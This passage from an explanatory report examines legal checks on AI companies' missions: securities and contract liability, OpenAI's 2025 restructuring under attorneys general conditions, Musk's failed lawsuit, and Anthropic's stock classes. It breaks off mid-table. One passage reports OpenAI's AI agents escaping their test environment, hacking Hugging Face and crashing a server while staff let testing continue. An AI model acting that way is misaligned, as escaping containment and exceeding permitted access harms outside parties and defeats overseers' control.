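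Specific statements are riskier for a company than broad ones about its mission. According to Ortutay, Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund. If Anthropic did not intend to keep the pledge when it told investors about it, they could prove that more easily than they could prove it lacked concern for humanity. It would also be easier to prove that a company lied about a model passing a particular safety test.

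Even a false statement leads to damages only if investors lose money. Suppose a listed AI company sells shares to the public at $83 and falsely claims in its prospectus that outside experts test every model. The price rises to $120, then falls to $90 when the truth comes out. Someone who bought at $120 could claim up to $30 a share under Rule 10b-5, after proving intent or recklessness. The same buyer would get nothing under section 11, because it caps the purchase price used to calculate damages at the $83 offer price, and the stock is still worth $90.

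If the stock price rises when the truth comes out, because investors are pleased that the company is spending less on safety, stockholders have no loss to recover, even though the company has betrayed its purpose. Securities law protects people who paid too much for stock, so it helps protect the mission only when neglecting the mission hurts the business.

The Securities and Exchange Commission can sue for penalties and court orders without showing that any investor lost money. But its job is to protect investors, so it would have to show that a statement about the mission was important to them. Private investors and their lawyers will probably remain more likely to bring these cases, especially after a sharp fall in the share price, because the settlements can be large.

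### Contracts

A company can also agree by contract with an outside party to pursue its purpose in a particular way. If the company breaks the contract, the other party can seek damages or sometimes a court order to perform, and the directors' safe harbor doesn't protect the company from that claim. People who aren't parties to the contract generally can't enforce it unless the parties intended it to benefit them.

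A contract works best when somebody wants to enforce it and can tell whether the other side has complied. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general partly work this way. A policy statement usually can't be enforced as a contract, because nobody has given anything in exchange for it. Elon Musk sued to hold OpenAI to its original mission, based partly on his donations, and lost in May 2026.

Business partners' contracts more often protect financial interests. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If a safety delay made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose some of that funding when it needed it. The delay would still be lawful under the PBC statute, but the directors would have to count the lost funding as part of its cost.

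Investors could also ask for terms that discourage unsafe releases. A foundation that lent money to an AI developer could reserve the right to demand early repayment if the company released a model that had failed an outside safety test. The foundation could enforce that term without owning $2 million of stock or arguing about what benefits humanity, because a judge would only have to decide whether the company had released a model that failed the test.

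## What did OpenAI's 2025 conversion change, and what did the attorneys general require?

OpenAI's October 2025 conversion ended the limits on investors' profits and turned its business into a PBC. The nonprofit kept the right to choose the directors and received about a quarter of the stock. In return for not objecting, the attorneys general of Delaware and California required the directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. This requirement goes well beyond ordinary PBC law. But nearly every PBC director also sits on the nonprofit's board, and the public knows little about how they apply the rule.

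### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors choose their own successors. The directors soon concluded that donations would not pay for their plans. In 2019 they moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary, organized as a limited liability company, so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion.

A limited liability company runs under a private operating agreement, and Delaware lets that agreement change or remove most of the duties that managers owe to investors. OpenAI's nonprofit directors controlled the subsidiary, and their duty was to the mission, which took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Investors knew this because each received a notice, which *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reproduces. The notice warned them that they could lose all their money and would be wise to think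 of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Investors and employees could earn only a certain multiple of what they had put in. With a cap of 20 times, for example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $200 million. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit had also reserved AGI for itself. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit's board could have decided not to sell AGI at all.

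In November 2023, investors saw how little say they had when the nonprofit's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and told Microsoft only moments beforehand.

### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 closing

OpenAI's investors wanted ordinary stock. According to Ebrahim, the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company became a more conventional business. The Japanese investor SoftBank also made new funding conditional on ending the profit caps.

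In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a PBC that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would become a minority stockholder and spend its money on health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review in October. In January 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the charity, as reported in The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

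OpenAI dropped the central part of the plan on May 5, 2025. The nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC, but OpenAI would still remove the profit caps. OpenAI told its employees that it had made the change after talking to civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general.

Not For Private Gain, which published the April open letter, thought this didn't settle much. In a second letter, it pointed out that the old operating agreement put the mission above everything else, while a PBC's directors would only have to balance it against other interests unless the certificate changed their duties. In response, OpenAI told Bonta that it was complying with the law and that many of its critics' arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

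The critics nonetheless won part of this argument. In September OpenAI promised that the PBC's charter would make the mission guide safety decisions, and said the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. The consumer group Public Citizen still asked both attorneys general to reject the plan, arguing in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

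OpenAI completed the conversion on October 28, 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, its chair, Taylor (2025), wrote that OpenAI had made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general, and that these changes had made it better.

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nonprofit manages the business | Nonprofit is a minority stockholder | Nonprofit chooses the PBC's directors |
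| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| Directors' duty | Mission first | Balancing | Mission alone on safety and security, otherwise balancing |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special role for the nonprofit | No special role beyond its safety powers and choice of directors |

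### What the nonprofit gave up and received

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Microsoft's stake as roughly 27%, with the other 47% held by employees, former employees and other investors. In 2023 Microsoft had held 49% and the nonprofit about 2%, but those figures leave out the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps.

The Foundation's share has since shrunk. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not for Private Gain calculates that the Foundation now owns about 22.3%, worth $190 billion, if all of that money bought new shares.

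Outsiders can't tell whether the nonprofit got a fair price, because that depends heavily on the old profit caps, and OpenAI hasn't published their details. Suppose, for simplicity, that the caps would have taken effect once the company had paid out $1 trillion in profits. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received 2% of the first trillion and everything after that. Under the new terms, it receives 26% from the start, ignoring later dilution.

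| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share, old terms | Nonprofit's share, new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | about $320 billion | about $340 billion |
| $10 trillion | about $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The two arrangements are worth about the same to the nonprofit when profits reach 1.3 times the level at which the caps take effect. Below that, the nonprofit does better under the new terms. It does much worse if AI becomes so profitable that OpenAI earns a large share of the world's income, and OpenAI had promoted the caps as a way to share such a windfall.

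The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would make the company worth over $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation could receive.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) objects that the warrant could tempt the Foundation to favor speed over caution. The warrant's long period weakens that objection, since a reckless launch that ruined the company in 2030 would make the warrant worthless. Still, the warrant and the shares give the Foundation, which is supposed to restrain OpenAI, a large financial interest in the company's growth.

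According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft also lost its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, but it kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. That access now includes AGI, once an independent panel verifies that OpenAI has built it.

### Why two state officials had a say

The attorneys general could intervene because OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity, whose directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman writing in 2017 that the only people OpenAI wanted to answer to were "humanity as a whole", which in practice meant answering to an attorney general.

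OpenAI's nonprofit had two especially valuable assets: control of the business and the right to profits above the caps. If it had given them up for too little, wealth that belonged to a charity would have passed to private investors. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation ruled out working for "the private gain of any person".

Delaware's attorney general had authority because OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit there. California relied on a statute that has its attorney general supervise charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California. Neither official has a general power to license AI companies.

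The attorneys general did not object to the conversion, but they did not formally approve it either. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" after a review of more than a year, for which her office hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit, agreeing not to object as long as OpenAI's information was accurate and the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit (California Attorney General, 2025). A San Francisco court would hear any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

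Lawfare argued during the negotiations that leaving such a consequential decision to two attorneys general exposed a flaw in how the law governs AI. That criticism seems right about the law in general, because Jennings and Bonta could bargain only over a charity's interests and so could not set safety rules for the rest of the industry. But without the charity, OpenAI could have become an ordinary PBC with no conditions.

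### Choosing and removing directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI through a special class of shares called Class N. As long as it holds one Class N share, it has a majority of the votes in elections for the PBC's board. It can also remove directors at any time.

According to Fried and Reiter, stockholders other than the Foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months if the holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. On a board of nine, that is three directors. Not For Private Gain describes the threshold as two-thirds of all the stockholders, which would be harder to reach. At closing, Microsoft held more than a third of the shares outside the Foundation, so if each share carries one vote, the other stockholders could not have removed anyone without Microsoft's support.

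Fried and Reiter think investors' power to dismiss directors has "little bite", because the Foundation can immediately choose the replacement. Not For Private Gain takes the power more seriously, because directors who know that investors can dismiss them may become more careful about opposing investors, even if a successor would hold the same views.

The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated purpose, sell the company or its main assets, or, generally, create new stock with the right to vote on directors. These vetoes add a protection that the PBC statute doesn't provide, since they prevent OpenAI's investors from removing the purpose even if they own nearly all the shares.

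This protection lasts only as long as the Foundation wants it to. California's memorandum leaves the decision to give up the Class N stock, "if ever", to the Foundation's board. If the board did so without a good reason, it would risk a lawsuit from the attorneys general for breaching its duty to the charity.

### Safety decisions without stockholders

The most unusual term, in Article III of the PBC's certificate of incorporation, requires directors to "solely consider the Mission" on "safety and security issues" and bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

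An ordinary PBC's board has to balance three interests. For this group of decisions, OpenAI's board has to ignore two of them.

In the earlier example, where a safety delay would cost $300 million, an ordinary PBC's directors could launch and cite the money as one of their reasons. OpenAI's directors could not count the $300 million as a loss to stockholders. If they believed waiting was better for humanity, they would have to wait, however much it cost investors.

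The rule still seems to allow financial arguments that are about benefiting humanity. A director could say that the $300 million would pay for safety research, that OpenAI must stay ahead to influence the industry, or that the returns would help the Foundation, a stockholder that spends its money on the mission. A board that wanted to launch could therefore still do so by giving these reasons in its minutes and leaving out stockholders' interests.

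It is unclear whether a certificate can replace balancing in this way, since the statute requires every PBC's directors to balance. The drafters seem to have anticipated this problem, as they wrote that the rule applies "having considered the appropriate balance" of the interests, as though the board had done the balancing once, in advance. California's memorandum also cites section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate change how a board manages a company. No court has tested this reasoning, but a challenge would probably fail. A sensible person could put safety ahead of profit, so the ordinary safe harbor would usually protect directors who followed the rule anyway. The certificate also states that directors do not breach their duties by following the rule.

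The scope of the rule is less certain. It covers everything the Foundation's safety committee decides, but neither attorney general's terms fully define "safety and security". Fried and Reiter expect it to apply broadly, because many AI projects raise some safety question. Not For Private Gain faults the rule for not clearly covering lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests may also conflict with the mission. For instance, a decision to oppose a safety bill might count as a security issue or as ordinary public relations.

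The rule also applies only to directors, but employees decide when to stop a test or whether a warning is serious, often without the board hearing about it.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The attorneys general required the Safety and Security Committee to remain part of the nonprofit so that someone outside the PBC's board could stop a release. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee has the authority to halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

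The committee's chair may not be a director of the PBC. The chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, can attend all the PBC's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. The other members may serve on both boards.

A contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The contract isn't public, and neither is the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. California receives the contract and must get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

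### Notice, meetings and public reports

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the PBC's control or mission, or to a reduction in its own Class N rights. Moving either organization's headquarters out of California requires the same notice. The attorney general can hire experts to review these proposals at the Foundation's expense.

The notice doesn't give Bonta a veto, so if he thought a proposal would harm the charity, he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to stop it. But he could do so before the deal closed, which is much easier than undoing the deal afterward.

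Senior PBC staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Delaware law requires a report only every two years, and only to stockholders.

The PBC must give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what the Foundation needs. In principle, the committee could ask for engineers to help it examine a model.

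Delaware required the PBC to carry out its mission using the principles in the 2018 Charter, which include a promise to stop competing with a careful rival. Not For Private Gain calls this requirement an important concession but notes that the promise isn't in the PBC's certificate, where it would bind the company more firmly.

### One group of people on two boards

Most critics of the final deal accept that the Foundation has real legal powers but doubt that it will use them. At closing, all the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that they "largely defer to Altman".

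The Foundation's directors are supposed to supervise the PBC's directors, but most PBC directors also sit on the Foundation's board. The Foundation's directors can remove a PBC director who neglects the mission, but they would usually be removing a Foundation colleague. People on both boards must serve the mission as Foundation directors, but as PBC directors they must also weigh stockholders' returns, except on safety and security. The attorneys general require them to take yearly training on this conflict, given partly by the PBC's compliance chief.

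OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because part-time directors who saw only the Foundation's papers would know less about the business and might be easier to mislead. But a director can receive the PBC's board papers without joining its board, as Kolter can, so the argument doesn't justify having so many directors on both boards.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That overstates the case, since the board had fired Altman two years earlier, but the reversal within days supports a weaker version of Weissman's point. Although the directors had the legal power to fire the chief executive, they could not run the company without its employees, and more than 700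 of about 770 threatened to leave.

Experts interviewed by CalMatters also saw many ways the for-profit company could end up in charge, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. They worried that OpenAI was misusing tax exemptions meant for charities.

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, worry about nearly the opposite, that a board accountable to no one could still ruin investors in pursuit of its own idea of the mission. They think the conversion changed little except the profit caps. Critics on the other side think it changed a great deal. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* describes the nonprofit as keeping a "narrower set of oversight powers", and Not For Private Gain calls the result a significant downgrade.

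The Foundation can still replace the entire PBC board, so its ultimate power is almost as great as before, but it no longer manages the business directly. The old agreement also required directors to put the mission first in every decision, including when they set prices or signed a deal with Microsoft. Now the PBC's directors may decide such questions based on profit, unless they involve safety or security.

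Fried and Reiter themselves doubt that the present directors will harm investors soon. OpenAI presumably chose directors who were unlikely to repeat the events of 2023, rivals have caught up, and if OpenAI abandoned a project, its engineers could take it elsewhere. For these reasons, the critics who fear a passive Foundation seem closer to being right.

The attorneys general say they will enforce the terms. Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", and Bonta promised to watch OpenAI closely. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's warning that such offices are often too busy and understaffed to police charities properly. Both offices reviewed a transaction worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but supervising the many smaller decisions that follow will be harder, especially when OpenAI controls most of the information.

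### The first year under the new terms

The clearest sign that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. The public doesn't know which models these were, how long they were delayed, or what worried the committee. The delays also don't show whether the committee would stop a release that mattered a great deal to the business.

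Since October 2025, firing Altman as chief executive has required the votes of two-thirds of the PBC's nonemployee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. This analysis came from an expert witness for Musk in the same trial, who had an interest in making the nonprofit look weak. The Foundation could in principle get around the rule by replacing the PBC's directors first.

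In July 2026 two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) connects their appointment with a possible stock market listing in 2027. Both banks are OpenAI customers. By Not for Private Gain's count, six of the Foundation's ten directors then had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides whether directors' outside interests affect their independence.

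The most serious test came the same month, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

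Not for Private Gain cites the incident in calling OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the safety rule. The public evidence doesn't establish noncompliance, because the rule forbids directors to consider stockholders' returns, and no one has shown that the directors did so or even knew about the earlier warnings. The incident is better evidence of a different weakness, which is that a committee of part-time directors can't veto a decision that never reaches it. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone told the committee before the attack, though it did assign the committee to oversee the investigation.

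The committee also seems to have had little staff support. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. By early September it still had no chief executive, and there was no public evidence that it employed anyone to oversee the PBC. Taylor testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit's committee can halt any release.

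In the same September review, Not for Private Gain checked all 20 of the officials' terms. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It listed OpenAI as potentially noncompliant with three: the safety rule, the Foundation's resources and the independence of the PBC's board. OpenAI's first annual report was not yet due.

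Later that month, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI models from human feedback and had left OpenAI in 2021. On joining the board, he wrote that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

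Christiano's appointment could also help reduce the overlap between the boards. By late October 2026 the Foundation needed a second director, besides Kolter, who did not serve on the PBC's board. Christiano would satisfy Delaware's condition by staying off that board, but California's requires "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's. If "current" means someone who was a director in October 2025, a newcomer wouldn't count. Bonta might not insist on that reading, since a new director with no history on the PBC's board is arguably more independent than an existing one.

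OpenAI's planned listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Selling new shares would reduce the Foundation's financial stake, but its Class N stock would still elect the PBC's directors. The committee's approval right is less secure because the Foundation and the PBC could agree to amend the contract that grants it. Not for Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both rights will survive the listing. The listing might also let the public read the contract, since companies that go public in the United States generally have to file their most important agreements.

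## What happened when Elon Musk sued over OpenAI's mission?

Elon Musk lost because he sued too late. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had missed the legal deadlines for claiming that OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, and the judge agreed. No court decided whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose. Before the trial, the judge ruled that a donor can sue to enforce the terms of a gift to a charity, which the law has traditionally left to state attorneys general.

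### Musk's gifts and the founders' promises

Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. He gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in the case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's earlier *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) put the total above $44 million.

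No contract or gift document listed any conditions. Musk relied mainly on emails. In June 2015 Altman sent him a plan for a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk answered, "Agree on all."

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations would pay for AGI. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow", while the other three seemed to favor adding a for-profit affiliate. That September Musk told them he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to the nonprofit, because otherwise he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

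Musk's lawyers later obtained Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from" Musk.

The judge said a jury could read these notes as evidence of an intent to deceive. They could also mean that the man who wrote them was reluctant to make a promise he might break. OpenAI didn't create its capped-profit subsidiary until March 2019, about 16 months later.

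Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying the rent until September 2020.

### What he claimed and what he wanted

Musk sued in a California state court in early 2024 and moved to federal court that August, adding xAI as a plaintiff later in the year, as Fortune (2025) reported. By then the complaint contained 26 claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers postponed most of the antitrust claims to a possible second phase. These were the main claims about OpenAI's promises:

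| Claim | Musk's argument | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI broke the conditions of his gifts | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI kept the benefit of his gifts without honoring an implied agreement | Too late |
| Breach of an implied contract | The founders' words and conduct amounted to a contract | Musk gave it up in October 2025, when the judge made him choose between it and unjust enrichment |
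| Fraud | Altman and Brockman promised to stay a nonprofit while planning otherwise | It survived the January 2026 ruling but did not go to the jury |
| Self-dealing | OpenAI did business with companies in which its directors had a stake | The judge dismissed it because Musk had no standing |

Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Shortly before the trial he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

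None of these claims required the court to decide what benefits humanity. Musk said he gave on two conditions, that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it be open source. A judge can check whether OpenAI met either condition much more easily than whether it fulfilled its mission. Gonzalez Rogers also told the lawyers that the risk of AI destroying humanity was outside the scope of the trial.

### Why donors usually can't sue

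Donors no longer own money they have given away, and a charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue. The law therefore relies on the attorney general to act for the public. This also protects charities from lawsuits by every disappointed donor, but the public can go unrepresented when the attorney general is too busy or unwilling to act. In April 2025, California's attorney general declined to join Musk's case.

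California courts began to relax the rule in 1964, when the state's supreme court held in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* that people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust, such as its trustees, could sue as well. A 2005 case extended this to a donor who had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The gift was supposed to support basic research, and the donor sued when the university failed to hire a qualified professor.

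The remaining doubt was over which edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the law by legal experts that courts often follow, to apply. The second edition, from 1959, said that a settlor, the person who creates a trust, can't sue to enforce a charitable one, but the third, from 2012, says a settlor can. Gonzalez Rogers followed the third edition in two rulings, discussing the question briefly in March 2025 and at length in January 2026.

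OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any legal interest in much of the money because he had donated it through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Fidelity and Vanguard. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction, but the firm becomes the legal owner of the money and the donor can only advise on where it goes. The judge disagreed with OpenAI because the funds had followed Musk's advice, and because OpenAI's rule would have made many charitable gifts unenforceable.

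Musk still had to show that he had created a trust. A donor who gives a hospital $1 million creates a trust if the money is for cancer research, but only makes a gift if it is for general expenses. OpenAI said Musk's money was for its general work. The judge left the question of whether he had created a trust for the trial, though she rejected the idea that a donor's condition must go beyond what the charity already plans to do.

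Her ruling is good news for donors who attach clear terms to their gifts. It would probably do much less for a donor who gave to OpenAI simply because they liked its promise to benefit humanity. Other courts also don't have to follow the ruling, because it is one federal trial judge's reading of California law.

The self-dealing claim failed because its statute is stricter about who can sue. Besides the attorney general, it allows suits by the charity itself and its current members, directors and officers, but Musk had left years earlier. The attorney general can also authorize an outsider to sue, but had not answered Musk's request when the court ruled in March 2025.

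### The 2025 ruling on an injunction

Musk asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop OpenAI's conversion while the case continued. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that they are likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that a court could not repair later. The judge also considers fairness to both sides and the public interest.

Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request for a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2025. She called the emails "highly suggestive" but said that whether they had created a trust was "a toss-up". There was also evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

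Much of the ruling nonetheless favored him. The judge wrote that if a trust existed, stopping a breach would be in the public interest, and using tax-subsidized donations to fund a conversion to a for-profit would cause irreparable harm. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, took her to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025).

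Musk also weakened his own argument when, the week after the court hearing, he and a group of investors offered about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. OpenAI asked how he could object to any transfer of the charity's assets except one to himself. The judge didn't need to resolve this question, but she noted that the bid undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

The judge offered an expedited trial for the fall of 2025, but it didn't start until April 2026. By then OpenAI had completed its conversion, so Musk was asking the court to undo the restructuring it had earlier declined to stop.

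### What the trial evidence showed about the mission

The judge limited the jury to an advisory role and split the trial into a liability phase and, if necessary, a later remedies phase, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jurors that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, replied that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and sued only after founding a competitor (The Next Web, *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*). OpenAI also said that Musk's donations had no conditions attached.

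Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that neither side had produced a "smoking-gun document". The judge said the case came down to whom the jurors believed.

Some of the evidence collected before the trial supported Musk. OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the for-profit subsidiary, and its representative testified that the cap on investors' profits was "north of $250 billion". When Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, learned of OpenAI's commercial plans in 2018, he wondered whether its big donors knew, because he couldn't imagine that they had funded open research so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

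But the evidence that the founders had agreed never to change OpenAI's structure is weaker. All of them, including Musk, discussed alternatives within two years of its founding, and the 2015 certificate promised open-source technology only "when applicable". Musk's argument that Altman and Brockman were not fully candid with him was stronger than his argument that his gifts came with firm conditions.

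### A verdict about dates

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They deliberated for less than two hours and never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, starting when he discovered the alleged wrong or had good reason to discover it. He filed his federal case on August 5, 2024, so his trust claim was too late if he knew or should have known before August 2021. For unjust enrichment, the cutoff was August 2022.

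Musk said he did not understand what had happened until 2023, when Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment. IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* reports that he testified he had believed Altman's reassurances before then.

That was hard to reconcile with the earlier record. Altman had sent Musk a summary of the for-profit subsidiary's terms in August 2018 and a draft of its public announcement in March 2019. Musk didn't reply to either, but when the press covered the subsidiary, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. In September 2020, Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

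Musk could partly answer the argument that he sued too late. Altman's 2019 message had assured him that investors "should never expect a profit", and the judge found no evidence that Altman had told him the size of the profit cap or how much OpenAI had moved out of the nonprofit. But the time limit for suing can start before a plaintiff knows every detail, and Musk had good reason to investigate once he was saying in public that a company had captured the charity.

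Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. She dismissed both claims because they were filed too late.

The jury therefore didn't decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken its terms. It also didn't decide whether Microsoft had knowingly helped, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the verdict as "a statement about timing, not purpose".

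### Was the lawsuit meant to help xAI?

OpenAI has maintained that Musk sued to hurt a competitor. Altman accused him of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit xAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and OpenAI filed counterclaims for unfair competition. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, the company called the case "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment.

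There is good evidence that the lawsuit had a commercial motive. xAI was a plaintiff, and one requested injunction would have stopped OpenAI from discouraging its investors from funding competitors. The judge found almost no admissible evidence that OpenAI had done so, and noted that xAI had raised more than $11 billion anyway. xAI also brought a separate case accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, which another federal judge dismissed in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

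OpenAI turned this complaint into a legal defense called "unclean hands", under which a court can deny relief to a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. It argued that Musk had tried to hire away its employees to build a rival. The jury never ruled on this defense, so Musk's motives and conduct were not the reason he lost.

Musk's motives also don't settle whether OpenAI broke its promises. A lawsuit like this is expensive, and if it succeeds, the money may go to the charity instead of the plaintiff. Few donors would pay for one unless they were very rich or had something else to gain, and both were true of Musk.

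### The appeal

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. His lawyer Marc Toberoff gave reporters a one-word statement, "appeal" (The Ringer, 2026). By May 26, his legal team was preparing for the appeal and a possible second phase on the antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*).

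The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). When Musk should have discovered the alleged wrong is mostly a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings backed by solid evidence. He would have a better chance if he could show that the judge applied the wrong legal test for when the time limit for suing starts.

Even if Musk won the appeal, he would probably need a new trial to prove that his gifts had conditions and that OpenAI broke them. OpenAI could also ask the Ninth Circuit to uphold the result on the separate ground that a donor has no right to sue. If the court agreed, it would overturn the ruling in the case that is most useful to other donors.

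## Who holds Anthropic to its purpose?

Two small groups can hold Anthropic to its purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the company's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Public stockholders can't outvote either group. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the trust is a stronger check on outside investors than on managers the staff supports.

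### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold the public only one of them when it listed in November 2026.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total |
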